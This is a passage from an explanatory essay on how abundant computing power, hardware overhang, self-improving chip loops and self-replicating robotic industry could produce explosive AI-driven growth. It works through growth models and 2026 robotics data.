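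Outside estimates give algorithms roughly half of the credit or more. Davidson and colleagues assume that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Because the two multiply, it is natural to divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, which gives algorithms 43%. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found that efficiency grows faster, about sixfold a year, which would raise the share to 56%. The tenfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected would raise it to 62%. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests perhaps 60% or 80%.

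Gains cannot be divided exactly between algorithms and computing power, because some algorithms are much more useful at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% in a small training run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. If a laboratory adopts such a design while expanding its computing power, the gain comes from both. OpenAI attributes the sharp acceleration of its pretraining in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

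### If every computer became a million times faster tonight

To separate the effect of hardware from everything else, suppose that every computer in the world becomes a million times faster overnight, including its memory and its connections to nearby chips, but uses no more electricity and runs the same software.

A sudden growth in computing power would help some ordinary calculations much more than others. In a weather model, halving the distance between grid points takes about sixteen times as much computation, because there are eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps. A millionfold speed-up allows five halvings, so a grid of 10 kilometres could shrink to about 300 metres. If the computation needed for a search doubles with every item added, the same speed-up allows only 20 more items, since 2^20 is about a million. Some encryption would fail. Most office software would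 seem no faster, because it already spends its time waiting for user input.

AI would change far more. A 100-day training run would finish in under nine seconds. Davidson and colleagues use the rule of thumb that each thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a millionfold increase would produce about two. That assumes there is enough good training data. The speed-up would not itself add any, although AI systems could quickly generate more.

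AI research would also no longer be short of computing power, its main constraint. Work that takes the 40 hours of chip time Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for each attempt at a research problem would take a seventh of a second. AI agents that are poor at choosing which hypotheses to test could test all of them. AI software would therefore soon improve, and the software loop might well begin within days.

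Physical processes would take as long as before. Cells would still need days to grow, patients in a drug trial months to recover, and concrete weeks to harden. Signals between continents would travel no faster, because the speed of light already limits them. More computing power also would not correct errors in existing software, such as a wrong formula in a spreadsheet.

The same speed-up in 1990 would have produced unbeatable chess programs and better weather forecasts, but probably not immediate strong AI, because researchers lacked today's training methods and had very little digital text to train on. The result would have resembled Vinge's glut of technical riches. In 2026, a sudden abundance of compute would be much more dangerous to existing institutions, mainly because of the software people have written since.

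### Hardware overhang

The second way compute can matter is by being plentiful when strong AI arrives. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with the case where the software comes before the hardware is cheap. In that case, the first powerful AI is very expensive to run, so it stays rare for a while.

Suppose a cluster of computers can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, or about 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If one copy of a finished AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s to work at a person's pace, the cluster can run about 11,600 copies. With 100 times the hardware, it can run more than a million. If the software allows it, the owner could instead use the original cluster to run about 116 copies at 100 times a person's pace, which would suit problems whose steps must be done in order.

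Shulman and Sandberg concluded from this that an early singularity would be gradual and a late one abrupt. If the software is ready early, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer that anyone can afford. There will be no spare hardware for more copies, so their number can grow only as fast as hardware does. If the software comes late, hardware will already be more powerful than a human-level AI needs, and it could immediately run a vast number of copies, or much faster ones. Someone who is pessimistic about software should therefore expect a long wait followed by a sudden change. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and gradual.

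If the stock of chips continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, as it recently did at the leading laboratories, it will grow about a hundredfold in four years. A delay of only four years in the software would then raise the number of copies that could run from 11,600 to over a million.

Both halves of the argument need correcting for the way companies now build AI. In 2010 it was natural to see the computer running the first AI as the scarce resource. Today training needs far more compute than running a single copy, so a developer has an overhang even if the software arrives as early as possible. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, explains that the end of training frees the hardware to run large numbers of copies. The 11,600 copies in the example are the early case, and even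 that is not a gradual start for the company that owns them.

The argument that a lot of spare hardware would be available if AI software arrived late is also weaker than it was in 2010. People then bought better computers for games, offices and websites, so hardware would have improved whether or not AI did. Much of the recent growth in chips comes from companies that expect to earn money from AI. If the software stalled for ten years, they would stop buying. The existing chips would remain, but the stock would no longer grow 3.3-fold a year. Software may also improve gradually. If each improvement makes AI somewhat more useful, people will use the spare hardware along the way, leaving less of it for the final improvement.

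### Thresholds in ability

If Anyone Builds It suggests that intelligence may have thresholds, which is another reason to doubt a gentle early singularity. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual in each generation but fast by the standards of evolution, and other animals had no time to adapt. Likewise, an AI that occupied a large share of the world's computers might be just intelligent enough to find better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards, the same hardware could run a thousand smarter systems, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb, so there seems to be plenty of room to make computers more efficient.

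OpenAI's records give some support for thresholds. As pretraining improved, particular abilities appeared at levels of loss that nobody had predicted. According to Free Press Journal, an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity (OpenAI's measure of loss) of about 0.76 was followed by a rapid series of answers to long-standing mathematical questions. But broad measures of ability move more smoothly. The evaluation group METR estimated that OpenAI's loss fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than in 2022–2025, with no equivalent acceleration in overall ability, Radar Digital reports. Single skills can therefore appear suddenly, but there is little sign yet of all abilities improving suddenly together. The more dramatic part of the argument also depends on better algorithms, with spare hardware making a software explosion larger but not starting it.

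The dispute has had practical consequences. Some people concerned about AI's dangers once argued for developing it quickly, so that the most capable systems would always use most of the available hardware and society could adapt to each one. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for moving fast. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the excuse hollow because he then rushed to build much more hardware. The complaint about consistency is fair, since anyone worried about an overhang should also want chip production to slow down. Sandberg had already questioned in 2010 who would want such a slowdown.

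### Brain emulation

Brain emulation is the route to strong AI that depends most on hardware, because it replaces a theory of intelligence with a very large simulation. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them in enough detail to see individual connections.
2. Software traces the cells through the images and produces a map of which neuron connects to which.
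3. Researchers assign each cell and connection a mathematical description of how it responds to signals and changes with experience.
4. A computer runs all these descriptions together, with a simulated or robotic body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

If the descriptions are good enough, the simulation behaves like the person whose brain it copies, even though nobody understands how the brain as a whole produces thought.

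The compute needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the emulation must include, which will remain a guess until someone makes one work. Suppose a brain has 10^15 connections and each needs a thousand operations a second. Each emulation would then need 10^18 FLOP/s, and the cluster in the earlier example could run about a dozen. If an emulation had to follow the chemistry inside each cell and needed a million times more compute, a single brain would take more than 80,000 such clusters.

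Once one emulation exists, its owner can copy it. In Robin Hanson's analysis, which Sandberg summarises, the number of emulations grows explosively, limited only by the cost and supply of computers to run them. Thousands of copies of an excellent chip designer, working faster than any person, could greatly increase that supply.

Sandberg suggested in 2010 that society might try to reach this kind of singularity before a late and abrupt AI one, by working harder on scanning and the relevant neuroscience. The plan makes sense only if hardware is the last ingredient to arrive, because the first emulations would then be expensive and their numbers would grow with the supply of chips. If neuroscience arrives last, the computers will already exist, and emulations will have their own hardware overhang. This second case looks closer to the present position. If computers became a million times faster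 tonight, laboratories could train new AI models by morning, but nobody would have a working description of a human brain to run.

### Large computers take longer to build

In practice, companies have to build the extra compute, and Epoch AI argues that this will slow growth. Renting a few hundred or thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying up to a billion dollars' worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion project needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build. A project costing $10 billion to $30 billion may need its own power plant, which takes two to three years. An investment of $300 billion could require new chip factories, which take four to five years each.

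Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Investors are unlikely to fund several increases at once, because they want to see what each one earns before financing the next. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would exist around 2030, but longer building times would delay it to about 2035.

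Builders can sometimes work much faster. The company xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledges that the extra delay for each tenfold increase might be four months instead of eight or more, and that automation could shorten it further. Still, construction is unlikely to cause a sudden growth in compute. A discovery that lets the same chips run ten times as many copies of an AI has much the same effect as ten times as many chips, and a company could apply it in all its data centres within days.

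### Computers that design better computers

Hardware can also cause an explosion by helping to improve itself. The simplest model of this is in Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, with V = e^W, so that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. The most realistic of Moravec's cases has people adding knowledge at a steady rate of 1 while computers add it in proportion to their speed:

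dW/dt = 1 + V

The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which becomes infinite at t = 0. Suppose that people alone would double the speed of computers every two years. Eight years before t = 0, computers contribute a fifteenth as much knowledge as people do, and hardware improves only 7% faster than usual. The contribution rises to a seventh at six years, a third at four years, and equals that of people at two years. In the model, V therefore becomes infinite just one ordinary doubling time after computers match people's contribution, so an observer who waited for clear evidence would get very little warning.

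Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because a new discovery often makes older ones obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computing. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power is proportional to W², and knowledge still becomes infinite in a finite time.

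In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) examined exponents between 1 and 2 using dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), whose solution becomes infinite at t = n. With an exponent of 2 that happens at t = 1, with 1.1 at t = 10, and with 1.01 at t = 100. We learn little from a singularity that distant, since something outside the equation will probably intervene first.

Solomonoff's model, which Sandberg also describes, adds money. Let C be the effective size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and the number of people stays fixed. If the community spends money on AI at a constant rate R, then

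C′ = R·x

Solomonoff also assumed that the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community, so x′ = A·C·x. Multiplying this by R gives C″ = A·C·C′, which integrates to

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

With R = 1, the spending at first adds machines equivalent to the whole human community each year. With R = 0.01, it adds 1% of that. If people alone would double x every four years, A is log(2)/4, or about 0.173. Direct integration then gives the following dates, which are slightly earlier than Sandberg's published figures of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years.

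| Spending, R | Years until C doubles | Years until C is 10 | Years until C is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 21.4 |

Spending a hundredth as much makes the time to reach infinity less than five times as long. The extra time comes almost entirely in the quiet early period, because in every row the community takes a little over a year to go from tenfold to infinite.

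These results can't support the hardware argument, although they are often associated with it. Solomonoff's timeline starts when machines already solve problems about as well as people, and Moravec assumed that faster computers produce more knowledge. Solomonoff's dates also assume that hardware improves in proportion to the research done on it, but semiconductor research rose eighteenfold after 1971 while hardware kept improving at the same pace.

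### The two chip loops

Davidson and colleagues describe the hardware feedback as two loops. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (chipmaking machines). Factories then produce better chips, which run more or better AI researchers, and these improve the chips again. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

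Whether the chip technology loop would accelerate also depends on the returns to research. Historically, these have been about 5, far above the threshold of 1, but the research inputs included laboratories, equipment and test production as well as thinking, and AI would supply only the thinking. If thinking has a weight a in research and the other inputs stay fixed, returns fall from 5 to 5a, so the loop would accelerate only if a were more than a fifth. Returns should also fall as chips get closer to physical limits. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that this loop alone would accelerate at about 65%, again leaving aside human obstacles.

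The software and chip technology loops are stronger together than apart. If software quality grows as C^r and chip quality as C^h, where C is now cumulative research effort, the number of AI researchers that a fixed number of chips can run grows as C^(r+h). Progress accelerates if r + h is above 1. With software returns of 0.7, the software loop alone would slow down, but adding chip returns of just over 0.3 would make progress accelerate. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance that the two loops together would produce acceleration. The result would be less sudden than a pure software explosion, because factories need many months to replace the world's existing chips.

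The chip production loop depends less on discoveries. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design pushes returns above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower returns, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Davidson and colleagues estimate an 80% chance that this loop would accelerate on its own and about a 90% chance that all three would accelerate together. These odds are higher than for software, but they apply only after machines can do the physical work of mining, construction and manufacturing. Until then, the supply of chips can grow only as fast as people can build factories, however good the designs are.

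## Radical robotics: machines that build more machines

Machines that could do all the physical work in the chip production loop could also build steelworks, power stations, houses and more machines like themselves. The amount of physical work done in the world could then grow much faster than the human population.

Robin Hanson thinks growth is slow today mainly because nobody can manufacture workers. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he writes that factories can usually double their capital within a few weeks to a few months, but the extra machines would have nobody to run them. If machines could replace almost all the workers, the economy might double every month or so. More detailed estimates put the doubling time closer to a year.

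### A whole industry that copies itself

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes many kinds of machine, spread over many factories, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Only the whole collection can reproduce itself, whereas the phrase "self-replicating robot" suggests one robot that assembles another from parts.

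A robot arm needs motors, the motors need copper wire, and making the wire requires a smelter, a mine and lorries. The smelter needs electricity and a furnace lining. If robots can do the work at every step, including building the next mine and smelter, the total stock of robots and equipment can double without human labour. If one step still needs people, growth stops when there are too few people to do it.

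Many of the first machines may be humanoid, since people designed most existing equipment for human workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect other shapes to replace them once factories no longer have to suit human bodies.

### Directed workers, autonomous factories and nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour. Manual workers carry cameras and microphones, and AI systems follow each worker's actions, advise them on the next step and adjust the plans of whole factories as the work proceeds. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at the cognitive work.

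By one estimate, physical output could rise about tenfold. Better guidance might make the average worker twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation might multiply output by another three, which is roughly the lead of top firms over average ones. Office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again. Together these factors give a twelvefold increase, which the estimate rounds down to ten.

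An estimate of ten seems high, partly because the first two factors overlap. A firm may be among the most productive because it employs the best workers. More output also takes more materials, and a cement works limited by its kilns gains little from giving its staff better advice. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used a narrower measure, output per unit of all inputs. By that measure, US plants near the top of their industry produce roughly 50% more than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of the gap. Whatever its size, the gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

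In the second stage, robots gradually take over the physical work until factories run without people. For one of their two estimates of the first doubling time, Davidson and Hadshar divide the value of a factory's capital by the value it adds each year. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives about two years. (Their appendix misprints both figures as billions and inverts the formula, but neither error affects the result.) If new capital starts producing as soon as it exists, growth compounds at 48% a year and the doubling takes 1.4 years. They expect skilled AI control to shorten this to about a year or less.

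The other method starts from a robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night and matches the best manual workers, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year and repays its cost in five months. But that price includes only a small charge for the factory that made the robot. The charge would be ten times as high if owners had to recover the factory's cost in one year instead of ten. After this and other corrections, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year, though they trust this method less.

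If technology stayed fixed, the number of robots would grow exponentially. It would grow even faster if experience made robots cheaper to build, because robots that are twice as easy to make multiply twice as fast. Data from other industries suggest that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. In the general growth equation, φ = 1 + 1/n, where n is that number of doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation reaches infinity after 2 years with n = 1, after 4.8 years with n = 3, and after 7.7 years with n = 5. Davidson and Hadshar warn that power plants or other equipment might get cheaper more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

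The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface for their mass and can take in material faster. Bacteria can double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could rebuild a modern economy, so they prefer animals with brains as a guide. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. From this, Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on how fast machines could double.

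If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 10^14 of them, or about 12,000 for every living person. Extending experience curves that far gives a doubling time for the robot population of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive case. The last figure is absurd, which is a reason to distrust all three. Fast-breeding animals such as rats are better evidence, but they show only that physics permits fast copying of something with a brain, because they do not need manufactured materials such as aluminium to reproduce.

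Energy production may be able to grow very fast without nanotechnology. Binder sketched a solar power system of thin, light panels built to last one year instead of twenty-five. The system and the factories that make it could together double every ten days to a month. Robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for them from physical first principles.

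### The von Neumann growth rate

John von Neumann, whose conversation with Ulam introduced the word "singularity", also worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This von Neumann growth rate depends on what each industry uses up, how much equipment it needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

A small example has two industries, a machine factory and a power station, and one kind of machine that can serve in either.

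- A machine in the factory makes two new machines a year.
- Each new machine takes one unit of energy to make.
- A machine in the power station supplies one unit of energy a year.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose there are 90 machines. With 30 in the factory and 60 in the power station, the factory can make 60 machines a year, and the power station supplies exactly enough energy to make them. Nine machines wear out, so the stock grows by 51, or 57% a year, and doubles in 1.2 years. If the owner splits the machines evenly, there is enough energy for only 45 new ones, so half of the factory stands idle and the growth rate falls to 40%. The stock grows fastest with twice as many machines in the power station as in the factory.

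If a machine in the factory makes twenty new machines a year instead of two, it can copy itself in 18 days. But the best possible growth rate rises only to 85%, a doubling in about ten months, because 95% of the machines now have to be in the power station.

With hundreds of industries, the same balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the annual output of each industry and g is the growth rate. A gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, D gives the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B gives the stock of equipment it needs. The von Neumann rate is the value of g for which the equation has a solution with every output above zero. That solution gives the mix of industries that grows fastest.

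### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder solved this equation with US data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Government input-output tables record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder combined these tables with figures on each industry's equipment and buildings, their depreciation, and how much of the time plants run. The calculation assumes that AI and robots can do every job and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

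In the model, every industry buys computing services to replace the thinking of all its workers, and robots to replace the physical work of its manual workers. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000, and one server with eight AI chips replaces more than a hundred workers. If plants run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance, output grows at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year, doubling every ten and a half months.

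The growth rate depends more on how many hours plants run than on the price of robots. It is 0.56, a doubling in 15 months, if plants run only as much as they do now, and 1.26, a doubling in under seven months, if they never stop. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers the central rate to 0.46, which is still a doubling every 18 months. Binder found similar rates for other rich countries.

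### Why a six-week payback does not double the economy in six weeks

A robot that does the work of a $30-an-hour employee for every hour of the year does about $260,000 worth of work. If it costs $30,000, it earns back its price in six weeks. This might suggest that the number of robots, and soon the whole economy, could double every six weeks.

But $30,000 pays for only a short period of use of a robot factory, a steelworks and a mine, not for building new ones. A single firm can buy more robots while existing plants have spare capacity. For the whole economy to double, the number of plants must double too, and they contain far more equipment than the robots do. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robots are only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction is 19.5% and machinery 17.1%. Even if robots and computing cost nothing, the growth rate would rise only from 0.79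 to 0.85.

The robot is like the very fast factory machine in the two-industry example. It copies itself quickly, but the economy's growth is limited by factories, mines and power plants, which take longer to build. The $260,000 is also based on today's labour market. Once robots are common, nobody will pay $30 an hour for work that a robot can do for much less, so a robot will take longer to pay for itself in dollars.

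### Ore, energy, construction delays and consumption

The table adds Binder's main corrections one after another, with plants running around the clock.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 |
| Industries pay for robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 |
| New buildings wait 6 months before use, equipment 1 month | 0.59 | 14 |
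| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 |

As mines turn to poorer deposits, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because metal mining is a small part of the economy.

Energy has a much larger effect. Building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity, the rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both at projected 2030 costs. The solar figure is probably too high because four hours of storage will not power a grid through the night, as Binder has since acknowledged.

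Delays reduce growth more when everything else grows fast. In an economy that doubles every ten months, steel that sits in an unfinished factory for two years could have helped to build several times its own value in new equipment. A two-year wait for buildings would by itself cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. The six months in the table is the average wait for materials, and it corresponds to about a year of construction because most materials arrive partway through a project. Most large factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

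Consumption reduces growth the most. In the last row of the table, people reinvest slightly more than half of output, far above the present share. Binder thinks rivalry would push the share higher still. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests all its output while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

### The years it takes to shift to heavy industry

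All these rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the US lacks. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output, about a sixteenth of its share in the fastest-growing mix. Much of the country's capital is in houses, shops and hospitals, which are little use for making steel.

Binder's more popular account, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), describes a model in which machinery and metals grow quickly from their small base. Electricity grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and new power plants need a lot of equipment. It doubles after about four years and again about two years later. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The prices of physical goods rise early on because investors compete with everyone else for machinery and builders.

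The timing depends little on how eagerly people invest. In a simpler version, investors put 13% of US output into a new automated sector, and total output doubles in about five years. With only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector soon reinvests far more than it receives from outside.

Binder also estimated how much faster the economy could grow if it changed its methods, using only techniques that exist now or did in the past. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments, and their vehicles need no driver's cab. Equipment can be cheaper and less durable, since there is little benefit in a machine lasting thirty years when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods also become attractive again, because industry in 1947 used more workers and less equipment per unit of output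 than it does now, and that saves money once labour costs almost nothing. With such changes, the central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The most certain of these gains comes from removing what exists only for human staff, which brings the rate to 0.88 even with construction delays, a doubling time of nine and a half months. The gain from flimsier machines is less certain, because engineers would have to work out how flimsy each type can be before it fails too often. The estimate also assumes that permits and other regulation take no time.

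### Chip factories, customers and regulators

Chip factories may hold back the whole process, because each takes four to five years to build and the economy would be doubling every year. Binder argues that chips are a small part of all the equipment an economy needs, so starting more chip factories early could make up for the delay.

That works only if the suppliers of chipmaking machines can expand as well, and a few specialised firms supply the most advanced ones. A table in dollars does not show such a bottleneck, and Binder accepts that the calculation may have missed one inside a larger industry. The number of chips needed also depends heavily on how much computing a machine worker uses. Binder's figure of more than a hundred workers per server rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that spans four orders of magnitude. If the brain's true computing power is a hundred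 times the central estimate, a server replaces about one worker, and the economy needs a hundred times as many chips. Better AI software would reduce that number.

In the fastest-growing economy, most of the output is metal, machinery and buildings that go to other factories. This is one answer to the objection that nobody would buy twice as many cars every year when people can already afford most of the cars they want. Consumers also want more than they have. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

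If industrial output doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in three to four years, and ordinary wants could absorb the growth for about that long. For growth to continue after that, people would have to want new kinds of goods, or states would have to keep building for military reasons. Limited demand therefore doesn't seem to prevent an industrial explosion from starting, but it could well end one.

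Governments could also forbid it. Binder doubts that all of them would, because a country that refused the robots would soon fall behind one that allowed them. Governments already restrict robots for other reasons. In late July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots on security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). A ban like this affects where companies sell robots more than whether they build them.

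Binder's argument is persuasive against a permanent worldwide ban, but it is a weaker reason to expect very fast growth. Mines, power lines and factories need land and usually permits. If every country took two years to approve each large project, growth would be far slower even if no country refused.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that those workers can learn the task quickly enough, and a country cannot retrain enough lorry drivers in a year to have twenty times as many toolmakers.

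Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because the rate of 0.79 follows from the assumption that machines can do every job. Binder makes a related argument that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

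### What robots could do in late 2026

Binder does not think hands are the obstacle. Amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. A person supplied the control in those cases, but Binder argues that an AI that can do every job a person does remotely could control such machines too. Davidson and Hadshar add that progress may be delayed because data about physical tasks are expensive to collect, whereas office work leaves behind documents and recordings that AI can learn from.

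Toyota's wheeled robot ELEY shows how a machine can gather its own data. According to Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*, it practised folding a T-shirt 1,500 times over two weeks and could then do it almost without error. It can also learn by watching workers who wear attachments shaped like its two fingers. A person would learn to fold a shirt faster, but the company could copy what ELEY learned to every other robot of the same type.

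Humanoid robots from the American company Figure also did some factory work. Over eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, they loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). They worked only about 26 robot hours a week in total, whereas the six-week payback is based on each robot working all 168.

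The Chinese maker AGIBOT (2026) reported that its robots did precise assembly work at a car-parts supplier in as little as 13 seconds per cycle, with a success rate above 99%. At exactly 99%, a robot working at that speed would fail about once every 22 minutes. That is acceptable if a person is nearby to deal with the failures. A factory without people would need far fewer failures, or other robots to handle them.

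Industrial robots, mostly arms that repeat programmed movements, far outnumbered humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million in use in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that pace the number doubles every eight years, rather than every year. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, and the federation forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029.

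Humanoids did multiply faster than that, but the counts differ. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 shipments worldwide, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts probably differ partly because they include different machines as humanoids. Some are small and cheap, such as the personal robot described in Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, which sells for about $3,000. The same article reports that China expected to make over 100,000 humanoids during 2026.

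AGIBOT took nearly two years to make its first 1,000 robots and about another year to reach 5,000, but only three more months to reach 10,000, in March 2026. It had made 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), so its latest doubling took longer, about six months. People and ordinary factories made these robots, so the figures show how fast a new industry can expand from a small start, not how fast robots could multiply by themselves.

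Forecasts and plans were much larger. TechNode cites a forecast of 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, and IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects over 510,000 in 2030. The forecast TechNode cites would mean a doubling every 16 months. Toyota planned to put 400,000 robots into its own and its affiliates' factories, with investment starting in 2028. Ekonomim calls all of them humanoid, but Darth Sahara (2026), in *Toyota направит 400 тысяч роботов на собственные заводы с 2028 года*, notes that the company had not disclosed how many would be. Half a million a year is far below the tens of millions in Binder's model, which starts only once AI can do all the work.

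Most humanoids did not yet do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, data collection and research, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots between them. In *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, Li (2026) judged that production had exceeded proven demand and that the robots had yet to prove reliable and cheap enough. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places. Factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids could do the work, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), and Counterpoint expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

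## Whether one cause can work without the others

Most products need some thinking, physical work and calculation, and each cause makes only one of these abundant. On its own, a cause may speed up growth permanently, raise output to a higher level, after which it grows at its old pace, or have very little effect.

Economists call a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect and a one-time rise in output a level effect. A large level effect can look like a growth effect while output is still rising. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive in a year when world output ends up at least 30% above its previous peak. At 30% a year, output takes just under nine years to rise tenfold, so a level effect of that size could keep growth explosive for that long.

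### A worked example of a bottleneck

Suppose a project spends 60% of its time on thinking and 40% on physical work, one after the other. Let T be the speed of the thinking and P the speed of the physical work, both equal to 1 today. The project's output per year is then

Y = 1/(0.6/T + 0.4/P)

Thinking ten times as fast raises output to 2.17 times its original level, and thinking a hundred times as fast raises it to 2.46 times. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise it to only 2.5 times, because the physical work takes as long as before. Infinitely fast physical work would raise output to only 1.67 times its original level, because thinking takes up more of the project.

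In this formula, thinking is a poor replacement for physical work. In practice it can replace some of it. A better design needs less steel, for example, and a builder with plenty of labour can try things out instead of calculating them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The general formula is

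Y = (0.6·T^ρ + 0.4·P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). The project above has ρ = −1 and an elasticity of 0.5.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the thinking | With unlimited thinking | With 100 times the physical work | With unlimited physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 39 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 16 | no limit | 6.3 | no limit |
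| 2 | 41 | no limit | 21 | no limit |

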